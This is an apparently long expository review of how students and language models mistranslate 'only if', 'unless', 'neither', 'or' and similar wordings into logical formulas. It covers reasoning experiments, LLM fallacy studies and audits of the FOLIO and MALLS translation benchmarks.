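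The difference was of borderline statistical significance, with only twelve sentences tested. The researchers also warn that the effect of word order is probably mixed up with the difficulty of telling conditionals from biconditionals. Copying the word order also can't explain the reversals with "only if", because "A only if B" is already in the right order for "if A then B". Students who reverse it are probably treating "only if" as a plain "if".

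People make a similar mistake in algebra. Barker-Plummer and colleagues describe an older experiment in which students had to write an equation for "There are six times as many students as professors at this university", using S and P for the two numbers. Of 150 students at calculus level, 37% reversed the equation, writing 6S = P. Some had followed the order of the words, and others had treated S as a label for students instead of a number.

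People make the opposite error with "if and only if". In the Bochum data, 628 of the 712 wrong formulas kept only one of its two directions. *Proof by Incomplete Enumeration and Other Logical Misconceptions* (Herman, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2008) reports the same error in interviews with seven University of Illinois undergraduates who had passed a digital logic course with a B or C. The students explained their reasoning aloud as they translated short instructions. None of them correctly translated "Use nutmeg if and only if you use cinnamon", and most reduced it to a conditional. People add a direction to "only if" but drop one from "if and only if", so they don't simply prefer the stronger reading of a sentence.

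### "Unless"

There is much less evidence on "unless". Grade Grinder students wrote 17,518 biconditionals in place of conditionals. About 10% of these (1,777) were translations of "unless", and 75% were translations of "only if". Barker-Plummer and colleagues do not report how many students translated "unless" correctly or made other mistakes with it, so we can't calculate an error rate from this figure. None of the 34 wording groups in the Bochum data contains "unless".

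It is also debatable whether those 1,777 answers are errors outside a logic course. The exercise uses the weak "unless", but a student who writes a biconditional has chosen the strong reading, which Allen and Engholm found in most legal uses. The formula that the Grade Grinder rejects may well be the right one for a statute, and a model that produces it is wrong only if the weak reading was intended.

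Neither collection includes data on how people attach an exception to a list, as in the rule about the resident's grant. The two scope categories together make up about 10% of the Grade Grinder errors, so people do misplace or omit brackets. But the exercise uses short sentences about blocks, so we can infer little from it about how often a trained person would attach an exception to the wrong part of a long legal provision.

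### "Neither", "none of" and "not both"

In the Bochum data, students wrote "or" instead of "and" in 334 of the 6,106 wrong formulas (5.47%) and made the opposite error in 70 (1.15%). Most of the difference comes from negated lists, so it may not reflect a general bias towards "or".

In 201 of the 334 cases, the student wrote `not (A and B)`, or a longer list in the same form, instead of negating each item separately. Killich and colleagues count this as "or" for "and", even if the formula contains no "or", because `not (A and B)` is equivalent to `not A or not B` under De Morgan's laws. In another 44 cases, the student wrote "or" between the negated items. Negated lists account for nearly three-quarters of this error. The mistake typically occurs with "neither ... nor" and "none of", as in the earlier rule about criminal records and unpaid taxes.

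Students also make the opposite mistake. In the "not all of" group, 67 of the 537 wrong formulas negated each item separately when only the combination should have been excluded. *Using Automated Theorem Provers for Mistake Diagnosis in the Didactics of Mathematics* (2020) lists this among beginners' frequent errors, based on teaching experience, and compares it to writing (a+b)² = a² + b². In both the algebra and the logic, students seem to apply a general rule for multiplying out brackets without considering what the symbols mean. That would explain why they treat `not (A and B)` and `(not A) and (not B)` as interchangeable and make the mistake in both directions.

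A more common error with "not all of" was to use an exclusive "or". Students did this in at least 224 of the 537 wrong formulas, counting all the ways of writing it. Herman and colleagues saw the same error in interviews, where one task was an apple pie recipe with the instruction "Do not use both allspice and nutmeg simultaneously". More than half of the seven students translated it as "allspice XOR nutmeg", which requires exactly one of the two spices, although the instruction also permits using neither.

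One student who translated "not both" as exclusive "or" checked the answer against only three of the four combinations of ingredients, leaving out the pie with neither. The correct formula and the student's formula agree on those three, so the check seemed to confirm the wrong answer. Herman and colleagues suggest that students make this error because they know "not both" from the phrase "A or B, but not both". In a rule that forbids holding a job and a scholarship at the same time, the error would exclude applicants who have neither.

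### Plain "and" and "or"

Students handle "and" and "or" well when there is no negation. In the interviews, they used "and", inclusive "or" and exclusive "or" correctly in almost every case. Nobody mistranslated "at least one type of meat", and only one student used an inclusive "or" for "roast beef or ham, but not both". Seven people are too few for a reliable error rate, but the larger collections show the same pattern. The apparent bias towards "or" largely disappears when negated lists are set aside. Roughly 84 of the 6,106 wrong Bochum formulas (1.4%) then have "or" for "and", and 58 (0.9%) have "and" for "or".

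The high percentages for "and" and "or" in the table of wordings do not contradict this. The simple "and" statements produced only 64 wrong formulas, in which students usually wrote "or" instead. The simple "or" statements produced 36. In 24 of these, the student joined three items with one correct "or" and one incorrect "and", giving `(A or B) and C` or `(A and B) or C`. Only six used "and" throughout. Mixed lists are easy to overlook in code because some of the connectives are right.

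"Either ... or" was harder. The Bochum exercises treat it as exclusive, and half of the 182 wrong formulas used an inclusive "or". As with "unless", whether an inclusive "or" is a mistake in a legal rule depends on the intended reading.

People also made errors with statements that required "at least" two of three conditions. Of the 206 wrong formulas for these statements, 31 required exactly two conditions, which excludes anyone who meets all three, and 28 required only one. Rules that require "at least two of the following" invite the same errors, even though that phrase contains no "and" or "or".

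### Database queries by untrained users

Unlike the students in these studies, many people who write search queries have not learned what the logical symbols mean. In *Tabular and Textual Methods for Selecting Objects from a Group*, Pane and Myers (2000) studied how untrained users express and interpret queries that select objects from a group. They found that people take AND to mean conjunction or disjunction, depending on context.

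A request for "the circles and the squares" has the same problem as "Children and teenagers qualify". Most people would expect every circle and every square, but a database that applies AND to each object returns nothing.

The low number of plain swaps in the logic courses may therefore be misleading for rules that list groups of people. Copying the "and" gives the right formula for a sentence such as "a is large and b is small", which joins two complete statements, but the wrong one when "and" joins two groups. People may simply be keeping the word they see in both cases.

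Pane and Myers also found that people interpreted the scope of NOT differently depending on whether AND or OR followed it. Under the usual order of operations, `not red and square` selects squares that aren't red. Someone who applies the "not" to the whole phrase would select everything except red squares, including blue circles. Brackets would normally make the scope clear, but the participants often ignored them.

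Pane and Myers designed an alternative to text queries, a table that users fill in without having to name the operators. Untrained users wrote queries more accurately with the table than with text, but they interpreted finished queries about equally well with both. The words AND, OR and NOT therefore seem to cause more trouble for people writing queries than for people reading them.

### What to look for in models

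If language models make the same errors as people, the wording of a rule should affect their accuracy even when the logical form stays the same. They should do worse on "A only if B" than on "if A then B". They should seldom swap "and" and "or" in simple sentences, but do so more often after a negation or in lists of groups.

These are predictions about translation. What people and models infer from a sentence that they have already read is a separate question, and models' scores on the Grade Grinder sentences are a more direct test. The human data also come mostly from learners, whereas a model may have seen many textbook explanations of "only if". The prediction for "unless" is the weakest, because it rests on a single count with no error rate. Each row of the table gives a case that separates the correct formula from the error:

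| Wording and intended reading | Correct formula | Error to expect | Discriminating case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only if B | `if A then B` | `if B then A`, or a biconditional | B is true and A is false |
| Q, provided P | `if P then Q` | `if Q then P` | P is true and Q is false |
| A if and only if B | `A if and only if B` | `if A then B` | B is true and A is false |
| neither A nor B | `(not A) and (not B)` | `not (A and B)` | only A is true |
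| not both A and B | `not (A and B)` | `A XOR B` | both are false |
| either A or B, exclusive | `A XOR B` | `A or B` | both are true |
| at least two of A, B and C | any two are true | exactly two are true | all three are true |
| members of groups A and B qualify | `A or B` | `A and B` | a person in group A only |
| Q unless P, weak | `if not P then Q` | `Q if and only if not P` | both are true |

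## Whether models share human errors in reasoning with "or" and "unless"

Logic students who write a biconditional for "only if" mistranslate it. Psychologists have mostly studied a different ability, drawing conclusions from sentences. Translating the rule about the resident's grant means writing `((A and B) or C) and not D`. Drawing a conclusion means combining the rule with facts about a resident. If she is disabled and has no other grant, she qualifies.

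A person or a model can be good at translating rules and poor at drawing conclusions from them, or the reverse. When a language model turns a law into code, it only has to translate, because the computer that runs the code draws the conclusions. A model's weakness at inference therefore affects the code only if the model is weak because it misunderstands words such as "or" and "unless".

### An illusory inference from "or"

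In 2004 the psychologists Clare Walsh and Philip Johnson-Laird gave people a problem much like this one:

- Either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden.
- Jane is kneeling by the fire.

Most people conclude that Jane is looking at the TV, but this doesn't follow from the premises. Let K stand for "Jane is kneeling", L for "Jane is looking at the TV", S for "Mark is standing" and P for "Mark is peering". The first premise is `(K and L) or (S and P)`, the second is `K`, and the conclusion is `L`. If Jane is kneeling with her eyes shut while Mark stands at the window and peers into the garden, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The same counterexample works if "or" is exclusive, because only the half about Mark is true.

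Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015), in *Illusory inferences*, tested the same pattern on 120 people with playing cards. In one problem, a hand holds either an ace and a queen or a king and a ten, and it also holds a king. Across four such problems, 90% to 94% of participants drew the illusory conclusion, in this case that the hand holds a ten. Only 13% to 14% drew an invalid conclusion on control problems, in which the second premise ruled out one of the options ("there isn't an ace"). People can evidently reason with "or", but they go wrong when a fact matches part of one option.

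Johnson-Laird's mental model theory holds that people reason by picturing possibilities in which the premises are true. In the problem about Jane and Mark, they picture Jane kneeling and looking, Mark standing and peering, or all four. They leave out the possibility that Mark stands and peers while Jane kneels without looking at the TV. On learning that Jane is kneeling, they keep only the pictures in which she kneels, and she is looking at the TV in all of them.

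Koralus and Mascarenhas (2013), in *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning*, keep the idea of mental models but add that the purpose of reasoning is to answer questions ("erotetic" means "concerning questions"). On their theory, people treat a disjunction as a question about whether they are in the Jane situation or the Mark situation, and treat the next premise as the strongest possible answer. "Jane is kneeling" matches part of the first option and nothing in the second, so people consider the question settled and forget about Mark. They can recover by asking a further question, such as whether Jane is looking at the TV, which brings the missing possibility back. Koralus and Mascarenhas prove that someone who asks enough questions of this kind will draw only valid conclusions.

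The erotetic theory also predicts that the order of the premises matters, since a question has to come before its answer. When Mascarenhas and Koralus gave another 120 people the card problems with the premises reversed, the error rate fell to between 81% and 84%. Mental model theory, as they understand it, predicts no such fall. But most people still made the error, and the erotetic theory can explain this only with an extra assumption. Mascarenhas and Koralus tentatively suggest that these people mentally put the premises back into the usual order.

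Both theories attribute the error to reasoning. *Reasoning with linguistic alternatives under cognitive load* contrasts such accounts with others that attribute it to interpretation. For example, a listener might take the first premise to mean that Jane is doing both of her things and Mark neither of his, or the reverse. On that reading, `L` follows from `K`, and the listener has reasoned correctly. *Indirect illusory inferences from disjunction* proposes another explanation, based on Bayesian confirmation theory, which deals with how strongly evidence supports a conclusion.

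Which account is correct matters for translation. Someone who reads a sentence as a stronger claim than it makes may write a formula that is too strong, but someone who understands the sentence and then reasons badly from it can still write the correct formula.

### Byrne's suppression task

In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne published an experiment on how people respond to an extra "if" sentence. One group read that Marian studies late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has an essay to write. A second group also read that she studies late if she has an exam. For a third group, the extra sentence was instead that she studies late if the library is open. According to *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020), participants had to assume the premises were true and choose which of three answers necessarily followed.

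In ordinary logic, an extra premise never cancels a conclusion, so all three groups should have concluded that Marian will study late. Only 38% of the group given the library sentence did so, according to *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023). The exam sentence had no such effect. Byrne argued that people can't be applying fixed rules of logic if extra information so easily suppresses a valid inference, and she took the result as support for mental models.

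Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen replied that the participants had made no error. Trehan, Laloi and colleagues (2005), in *The Suppression Task Revisited*, set out their argument. People understand the first sentence as a defeasible rule: an essay keeps Marian in the library late as long as nothing unusual gets in the way. The sentence about the library makes them think of one such obstacle, namely that the library might be closed. They therefore combine the two sentences into one rule:

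`if essay and open, then studies late`

Nobody has told them that the library is open, so they are right to withhold the conclusion. An exam is just another reason to study, so the rule becomes `if essay or exam, then studies late`, and the essay alone is still enough to support the conclusion.

Trehan and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten people who had no background in logic and let them answer in their own words. Most of the answers fitted the defeasible account, if that account also allowed for people who took the library sentence to mean that Marian studies late whenever the library is open. Byrne's fixed answers had not let people express that reading. Ten people are too few to settle the dispute, but the result shows how a fixed set of answers can make a different reading look like a mistake.

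Like Byrne's participants, a translator of laws has to decide whether a second condition is an alternative or an additional requirement. "A resident qualifies if she is disabled" and "A resident qualifies if she applies by June" have the same form, but the deadline is almost certainly an additional requirement. Code that treats the conditions as alternatives, with `disabled or applied`, would pay every applicant, disabled or not.

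### Evidence on "unless"

The library sentence works like an exception, since Marian studies late if she has an essay to write, unless the library is closed. But Byrne's participants never saw the word "unless". Magnus's question about Ingmar tests the word more directly, and most of his logic students took it in the strong sense, but this was an informal poll of one class.

A larger experiment on "if" offers indirect support. The strong "unless" differs from the weak one as a biconditional differs from a conditional, so people who strengthen "if" might also strengthen "unless". Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 313 speakers of Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Participants read, for example, that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn and that nobody had mowed it. On average, they answered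 more than 88% of such questions by saying that Paul had not got the money, although the conditional alone leaves this open.

But they didn't strengthen every "if". When they read "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" and knew that John wasn't hungry, they still concluded that there was pizza in the oven. Such sentences got this kind of answer 57% of the time. Context therefore affects how people understand "if", and it probably affects "unless" as well. The 88% doesn't measure how often people understand "unless" in the strong sense, which would need its own experiment.

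### The fallacies of 38 models

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make the errors that the erotetic theory predicts for people. They used a program that implements the theory to generate 383 problems, each of which should lead to a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The problems were set in stories about invented planets, creatures or substances, so the models were unlikely to have seen them before. The researchers asked what, if anything, followed, and used a solver to check each answer against the premises.

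In one problem, the first premise was that moon 2 either is or isn't visible to the naked eye, which is always true. The second was that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible, but both premises would also be true if only asteroid B were visible.

For each model, the researchers calculated a fallacy rate, the share of its wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy. They compared this rate with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Models with higher ratings tended to have higher fallacy rates, with a rank correlation (rho) of 0.360 and a p-value of 0.0265. This is a moderate tendency with many exceptions, since a rho of 0 means no tendency to rise or fall together and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

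It does not mean that better models err more, because the fallacy rate leaves out all the correct answers. In this invented example, the stronger model makes fewer errors and fewer fallacies, yet has the higher fallacy rate:

| | Wrong answers | Predicted fallacies | Fallacy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Stronger model | 100 | 40 | 40% |

In the study, the share of correct answers averaged 40.6% and had no relation to the rating (r = 0.004). Richardson and colleagues also found no significant relation between the rating and the share of all answers that were fallacies. But higher-rated models' errors were more often of the predicted kind.

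The researchers did not give the 383 problems to people, so "human-like" here means "predicted by the erotetic theory". They also chose problems expected to produce fallacies, so the accuracy figures don't describe reasoning with "or" in general. In the sample prompts, they told the models to answer immediately, and they limited reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to 2,400 tokens (pieces of text) for that work. Current models with more time to reason may do much better.

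Reversing the premises turned half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies and 46% of ChatGPT-4o's into correct answers. In the card experiment, it removed about a tenth of people's errors. The problems were different, so the effects aren't strictly comparable, but the models seem to depend more on the order of the premises than people do.

### How models read "or"

An early comparison found that some models understood "or" much as people do. For *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues (2024) converted the pictures in other researchers' experiments with people into text. Each item described three open boxes and a closed "mystery box" with the same contents as one of them. A character then said, for example, that the mystery box contained a blue ball or a yellow ball, and the model judged the statement good or bad. If all the open boxes contain only yellow balls,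 this statement is literally true, but anyone who rejects it has also taken it to mean that the mystery box might contain a blue ball.

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70b came closest to the human results, with an overall fit (adjusted R²) of 0.68 and 0.66, where 1 is a perfect fit. The other three models that the researchers examined closely had fits between 0.18 and 0.42. But Llama-2-70b's fit was 0 for statements that it was "possible" for the box to contain one colour or the other. All of these models are now obsolete.

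Tanaka, Matsuoka and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models*, used the same method of turning pictures into text to study a related bias. People tend to overlook cases where a sentence is true because there are none of the things it mentions. They take "Each circle is red or blue" to imply that there are circles of both colours, and "Fewer than three circles are red" to imply that at least one is red. When no circle was red, people accepted the "fewer than three" sentence in 39% to 65% of trials, depending on which sentences they had seen before. GPT-5 nano accepted it in about 99% of trials and Gemma-3-27B in at least 95%, consistent with the literal reading.

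Llama-4 Scout's rates varied from 30% to 74%. People accepted such a case more often after the experiment had made them choose a similar one, while Llama-4 Scout accepted it less often. The experiment used sentences with "or" only to prepare for the "fewer than three" sentences, so it is a follow-up to the 2024 study, not a replication of its results on "or".

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It varied how long a model could think and tested whether the model would conclude that a speaker who used "or" believed "not both". Qwen3-32B chose this reading 46.5 percentage points less often with thinking switched on. GPT-5 chose it 18.8 points less often at the highest effort than at the lowest. Of 40 open models, 30 became more literal about "or", about "some" (which people usually take to mean "some but not all"), or about both.

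The researchers also interrupted models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. After 128 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose "not both" more often than with no reasoning, but by the end it had largely abandoned that reading. Not all models followed this pattern. Thinking made DeepSeek-V4 less literal about "some", and the direction of the change in Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the question's format.

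An "or" between qualifying conditions is normally inclusive, so a model that reads it literally, without an implied "not both", is more likely to translate it correctly. But if a judge may impose "a $500 fine or ten days in jail", the literal reading is wrong on Adams and Kaye's view, because it allows both penalties.

Models also differ from people in reasoning about permission and duty. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested seven models on 200 inferences, many of which everyday reasoning and standard formal logic treat differently. People told "You may have cake or fruit" normally infer that they may have cake, but standard logic does not allow this inference. Standard logic does allow inferring "You must tell the truth or lie" from "You must tell the truth", which sounds absurd. Each model matched the everyday judgment on this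 second pattern less than half the time. The models did better on the first, which suggests that they wouldn't always mistranslate a permission such as "Tenants may keep a cat or a dog".

Ozeki and colleagues found that, in several cases, ordinary models told to reason step by step came closer to everyday judgments than comparable reasoning models did. Asking the reasoning models to use common sense brought their answers closer to those judgments, but did not fully align them. The researchers set the everyday answers themselves, so the scores measure agreement with experts in logic rather than with a sample of the public.

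Language models share some human habits with "or". In logic, repeating an option after "or" adds nothing. But if someone will move to France or Spain temporarily, or to Germany or France permanently, the second "France" stands for a different possibility. *France or Spain or Germany or France* reports that people find such repetition natural in context, and a 2026 paper with the same title reproduces the effect in language models.

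### How models read "if" and handle exceptions

Morosi and colleagues also gave their questions about Paul and the pizza to 25 models. Most of the models read "if" the same way in every question, whereas people changed their reading to suit the sentence. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the truth table and did not infer that Paul had gone without the money. Another eight read every "if" as "if and only if". One of these eight, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the expected human answer to 97% of the questions about promises like Paul's but to only 17% of those like the pizza one.

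On a test of promises, a model that always writes a biconditional will closely match human answers, and one that never does will appear to follow formal logic, even if neither takes the context into account. To show whether a model uses context, a test needs both sentences that people usually read as biconditionals and sentences that they don't.

For rules with exceptions, the available results show more about how accurate models are than about whether they reason like people. *DERELAB* (2026) reports that reasoning models clearly outperformed ordinary ones at defeasible reasoning. The hardest task was to decide whether a new fact strengthened a conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. Byrne's participants faced a similar task with the library sentence. A model that does well at this task may still attach an "unless" to the wrong part of a rule.

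### From shared fallacies to shared mistranslations

Suppose a model and most people make the same error about Jane and Mark. We could predict a mistranslation from this only if we knew that the error came from how they understand the first premise. If they forget about Mark when they read the second premise, the formula is unaffected. The correct formula, `(K and L) or (S and P)`, keeps every "and" and "or" where the sentence has it, and students seldom get such sentences wrong. Their typical errors, such as writing `not (A and B)` for "neither A nor B", occur without a second premise.

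The model would also have to keep the same reading when the task changes from answering a question to writing code. That is doubtful if even a new question format can reverse a result, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. And the model would have to share the human reading in the first place. The experiments on "or" and "if" suggest that many models are more literal than people, which leads to different predictions about their formulas:

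| Wording | If the everyday reading carries over | If the literal reading carries over | Discriminating case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | `A XOR B` | `A or B` | both are true |
| if A then B | `A if and only if B` | `if A then B` | A is false and B is true |
| Q unless P | `Q if and only if not P` | `if not P then Q` | both are true |
| you may do A or B | `may(A) and may(B)` | `may(A) or may(B)` | only A is permitted |

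The row for "unless" is an extrapolation from "if". Neither column is always correct, because the intended reading depends on the rule. A model that reads rules literally should avoid some typical human errors when the rule is meant literally, but make errors of its own when the drafter relied on everyday usage.

Only a comparison of translations can test these predictions. Richardson, Tsvilodub, Morosi and their colleagues all asked models for conclusions or judgments, so their results can't show whether people and models mistranslate the same sentences. Models' translations of the Grade Grinder sentences come closer to such a test. But most of the student figures, like the fallacy rate, are shares of the wrong answers, not of all answers, so a model could match them and still make far fewer mistakes.

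## What translation benchmarks show about "and", "or" and "not"

Researchers have also tested models on translation itself, in part with the same sentences that students got wrong. A model translates an English sentence into a formula, and a program compares it with a reference formula. Most of these benchmarks report only the share of formulas that pass, so readers can't tell whether a model wrote "or" for "and". The scores also depend on the reference formulas, many of which are wrong.

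The two best-known datasets, FOLIO and MALLS, use first-order logic, which adds "for every x" and "there is an x" to the connectives. "Every cube is small" becomes `for every x, if cube(x) then small(x)`. FOLIO consists of short stories by expert writers. Each story is several sentences long and comes with conclusions labeled as following from the story, contradicting it or doing neither. MALLS contains about 28,000 separate sentences, each with a formula. GPT-4 generated all the pairs, and people checked 1,000 of them for use as a test set.

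### Errors in the reference formulas

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited 275 FOLIO entries and the first 100 entries of the MALLS test set. Two reviewers trained in logic each took half of the entries, then checked each other's half and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For comparison, the audit also included 213 sentences from the Grade Grinder, whose formulas instructors had already validated with an automatic tool.

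| | FOLIO | MALLS | Grade Grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries reviewed | 275 | 100 | 213 |
| Wrong reference formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) | 0 |
| of these, malformed | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| of these, well formed but wrong in meaning | 88 | 39 | 0 |
| Ambiguous sentence | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) | 18 (8.4%) |

The 42.5% figure for FOLIO is the share of entries, not sentences, with a wrong formula. Of the 275 entries, 202 are single-sentence conclusions and 73 are whole stories of about six sentences each, and one mistake makes the whole story count as wrong. If each wrong entry has only one wrong sentence, 18% of the about 640 sentences have a wrong formula. The share is higher if some stories contain several mistakes.

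Brunello and colleagues list several kinds of wrong meaning, including missing information and faulty logical structure. They don't count the formulas with a wrong connective, but their examples show that such errors occur. In one FOLIO story, all "young children and teenagers" in a school club who have academic ambitions attend the school. The reference formula joined the two groups with exclusive "or", so it applied to members of one group but not to anyone in both. The auditors changed it to inclusive "or", which is also the correct connective for "Children and teenagers qualify".

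Nobody is both a young child and a teenager, so the two versions treat every real club member alike. A solver can use this fact only if somebody adds it as a background rule. Without that rule, a model that correctly wrote `child or teenager` would have failed an equivalence check against the original formula. Brunello and colleagues gave the solver 41 such rules for the Grade Grinder sentences, such as "no block has two shapes", but added none for FOLIO or MALLS.

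A MALLS example contains the error that students make most often. The sentence is "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", and the reference formula reversed the conditional:

`if relaxing, then scenery and activities`

The correct formula is `if scenery and activities, then relaxing`. A stressful trip with beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities breaks this rule but satisfies the reversed one. GPT-4 generated the reversed formula, and the human checkers missed the mistake.

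Experts wrote the formulas in FOLIO and a model wrote those in MALLS, so sorting the errors in both datasets by connective would give a rough comparison of human and model mistakes. The auditors published an explanation with each correction, which makes such a count possible.

Some MALLS entries can't test a connective. The auditors often found that the vocabulary combined two conditions into one, as in `WorksInNewsIndustryAndReportsOnEvents`. A model that receives this as a single condition doesn't have to join the two parts with a connective. The auditors split such conditions in two.

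The corrections had a large effect on scores. Brunello and colleagues gave three models the vocabulary for each entry and used a solver to check whether their formulas were equivalent to the reference formulas:

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
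| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

The gains range from 11 to 23 percentage points on FOLIO and from 16 to 20 on MALLS. On FOLIO, the three models scored about the same with the original formulas, but Gemma 4 leads by almost 13 points with the corrected ones.

Part of the gain may come from the auditors' corrections to the vocabulary rather than from fairer scoring. The models received the corrected version in the second test, and its clearer list of conditions could have helped them write better formulas.

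Even the corrected data keep only one formula for each ambiguous sentence. The auditors always chose the exclusive reading of "either ... or", for example, so a model that chose the inclusive one was still marked wrong. On the 49 MALLS sentences with a single defensible reading, Gemma 4 got three wrong, a score of 93.9%. The other two models did slightly worse on these sentences than on the whole set, so ambiguity can't explain most of their failures.

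### Scores that hide connective errors

Before the audit, models already seemed to translate MALLS better than FOLIO. GPT-4 got about 52% of FOLIO right without examples in the prompt and 62% with them, but scored around 80% on MALLS. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), Brunello, Geatti and colleagues examined how each dataset's creators had calculated these figures.

FOLIO used a solver to work out from the model's formulas whether the conclusion followed, and the translation passed if the answer matched the label. It didn't compare the model's formulas with the reference formulas, so the test works whatever names the model gives to the conditions. But a story with one mistranslated sentence can fail just like a story in which every sentence is wrong. A translation can also pass with a faulty formula, for example if the model writes "or" for "and" in a sentence that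 the conclusion doesn't depend on.

For MALLS, the main measure was a truth-table score, called the logical equivalence or LE score. A program pairs the conditions in the two formulas, lists every combination of true and false, and counts how often the formulas agree. Brunello and colleagues show what can go wrong with the sentence "Every country located in EU is an EU country":

- Reference formula: `for every x, if country(x) and in EU(x), then EU country(x)`
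- Model's formula: `for every x, if country in EU(x), then EU country(x)`

Both translations are sound, but the model uses one condition where the reference formula has two. The program pairs "in EU" with "country in EU" and "EU country" with itself, and leaves "country" unmatched. The three conditions give eight combinations of true and false, and the formulas give different results only when "in EU" is true and the other two are false. In that case, the pairing makes "country in EU" true of something that isn't a country. The model's sound translation therefore scores 7/8, or 0.875.

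Some of the other combinations are impossible too, such as an EU country that isn't a country, but the calculation gives them the same weight as possible ones. It also ignores "for every" and "there is", so a model that replaced "every country" with "some country" would get a perfect score.

The same score can make a serious connective error look minor. In the rule about the resident's grant, a formula that wrongly applies the exception only to disabled residents matches the intended one in 14 of the 16 combinations, so it also scores 0.875, like the sound translation about the EU.

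The MALLS paper also reports BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many short runs of words or symbols two texts share. A model loses points for choosing different names or an equivalent form, so the sound EU translation scores about 0.18. But replacing one "and" with "or" in a long formula changes a single symbol and leaves most of the shared runs intact, so the score stays high.

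Brunello and colleagues compared BLEU and the truth-table score with an equivalence check on translations by four models. The average truth-table scores all fell between 0.91 and 0.94, even where the share of equivalent formulas was as low as 0.72. The truth-table score correlated only moderately with the equivalence check, with coefficients between 0.44 and 0.64. BLEU's correlation with the check ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 and depended heavily on the dataset.

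The instructions for the people who checked the MALLS test set made matters worse. They treated the conditional, "and" and the biconditional as sometimes interchangeable. For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", they accepted this formula:

`there is an x such that if turtle(x), then shell(x) and can swim(x)`

This formula is true whenever at least one object isn't a turtle, so it would hold even in a world without turtles. Checkers who followed these instructions could approve translations that confuse "and", "if" and "if and only if", which are errors a test of connectives should catch.

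### Translation with a fixed vocabulary

Brunello and colleagues, who work at the University of Udine in Italy, designed their own experiment to avoid these problems. They separated two tasks that earlier tests had combined, choosing the conditions and joining them. The model received the conditions with their meanings and only had to write the formula. For "Tom likes every cat that is red", it might get `cat(x)`, `red(x)` and `likes(x, y)`, along with some conditions that it didn't need. The correct formula is:

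`for every x, if cat(x) and red(x), then likes(Tom, x)`

The solver Z3 then searched for a situation in which the model's formula and the reference formula had different truth values. If none existed, the formulas were equivalent, and the answer counted as correct even if the two were written differently.

The test used 159 sentences from Grade Grinder exercises and 1,565 from FOLIO stories. The four chat models translated each sentence five times. The table gives their average accuracy and their results on a second task, picking the correct formula from a list.

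| Model | Translation, Grade Grinder | Translation, FOLIO | Choice, Grade Grinder | Choice, FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .84 | .73 | .88 | .89 |
| o3-mini | .94 | .80 | 1.00 | .95 |
| Qwen3-8B | .84 | .72 | .96 | .92 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | .85 | .74 | .98 | .94 |

Newer models outperform all four, and the researchers did not try to find the best prompt, so the figures are a lower limit on what models can do. The two Qwen models had the same average translation accuracy with thinking on or off.

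All four models scored 11 to 14 points higher on Grade Grinder than on FOLIO, even though Grade Grinder's formulas are more complicated. Nearly half of them contain three or more connectives or quantifiers, compared with 23% in FOLIO. The researchers suspected that FOLIO's reference formulas were the cause and examined 302 sentences that both GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini had failed in all five attempts. The reference formula was wrong for 93 of these sentences, nearly a third. If o3-mini was right in all 93 cases, its true FOLIO score would be about .86 instead of .80.

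The choice task tested connectives more directly. The researchers made up to eight faulty versions of each correct formula, each with a single edit that replaced one connective with another, swapped "for every" and "there is", or added or removed a "not". One faulty version of the formula about Tom is `for every x, cat(x) and red(x) and likes(Tom, x)`, which means that everything in the world is a red cat that Tom likes. When the chat models saw the correct formula alongside the faulty ones, they chose it 88% to 100% of the time. Guessing among nine formulas would be right 11% of the time.

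None of the edits moved a bracket, so the task doesn't test whether a model can tell `(A or B) and not C` from `A or (B and not C)`. Brunello and colleagues also don't report which kind of edit misled the models.

A ranking task tested how well the models recognised equivalent formulas. Each model ranked a list containing the correct formula, an equivalent version produced with a rule of logic such as one of De Morgan's laws, three faulty versions and two versions of the correct formula's negation. GPT-4o-mini put the two correct formulas at the top for only 57% of the Grade Grinder sentences and 64% of the FOLIO ones, compared with 98% and 94% for o3-mini. GPT-4o-mini could often spot a wrong connective but had more trouble recognising that two differently built formulas meant the same thing.

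**Exclusive "or" is missing from this experiment.** The Grade Grinder formulas never use XOR, so the researchers removed 102 FOLIO sentences whose reference formulas used it. The prompt also gave the models no XOR symbol. The results are therefore little evidence of how models translate "either ... or", and a model could not easily have made the students' mistake of writing `A XOR B` for "not both". The later audit restored exclusive "or" but did not report separate results for it.

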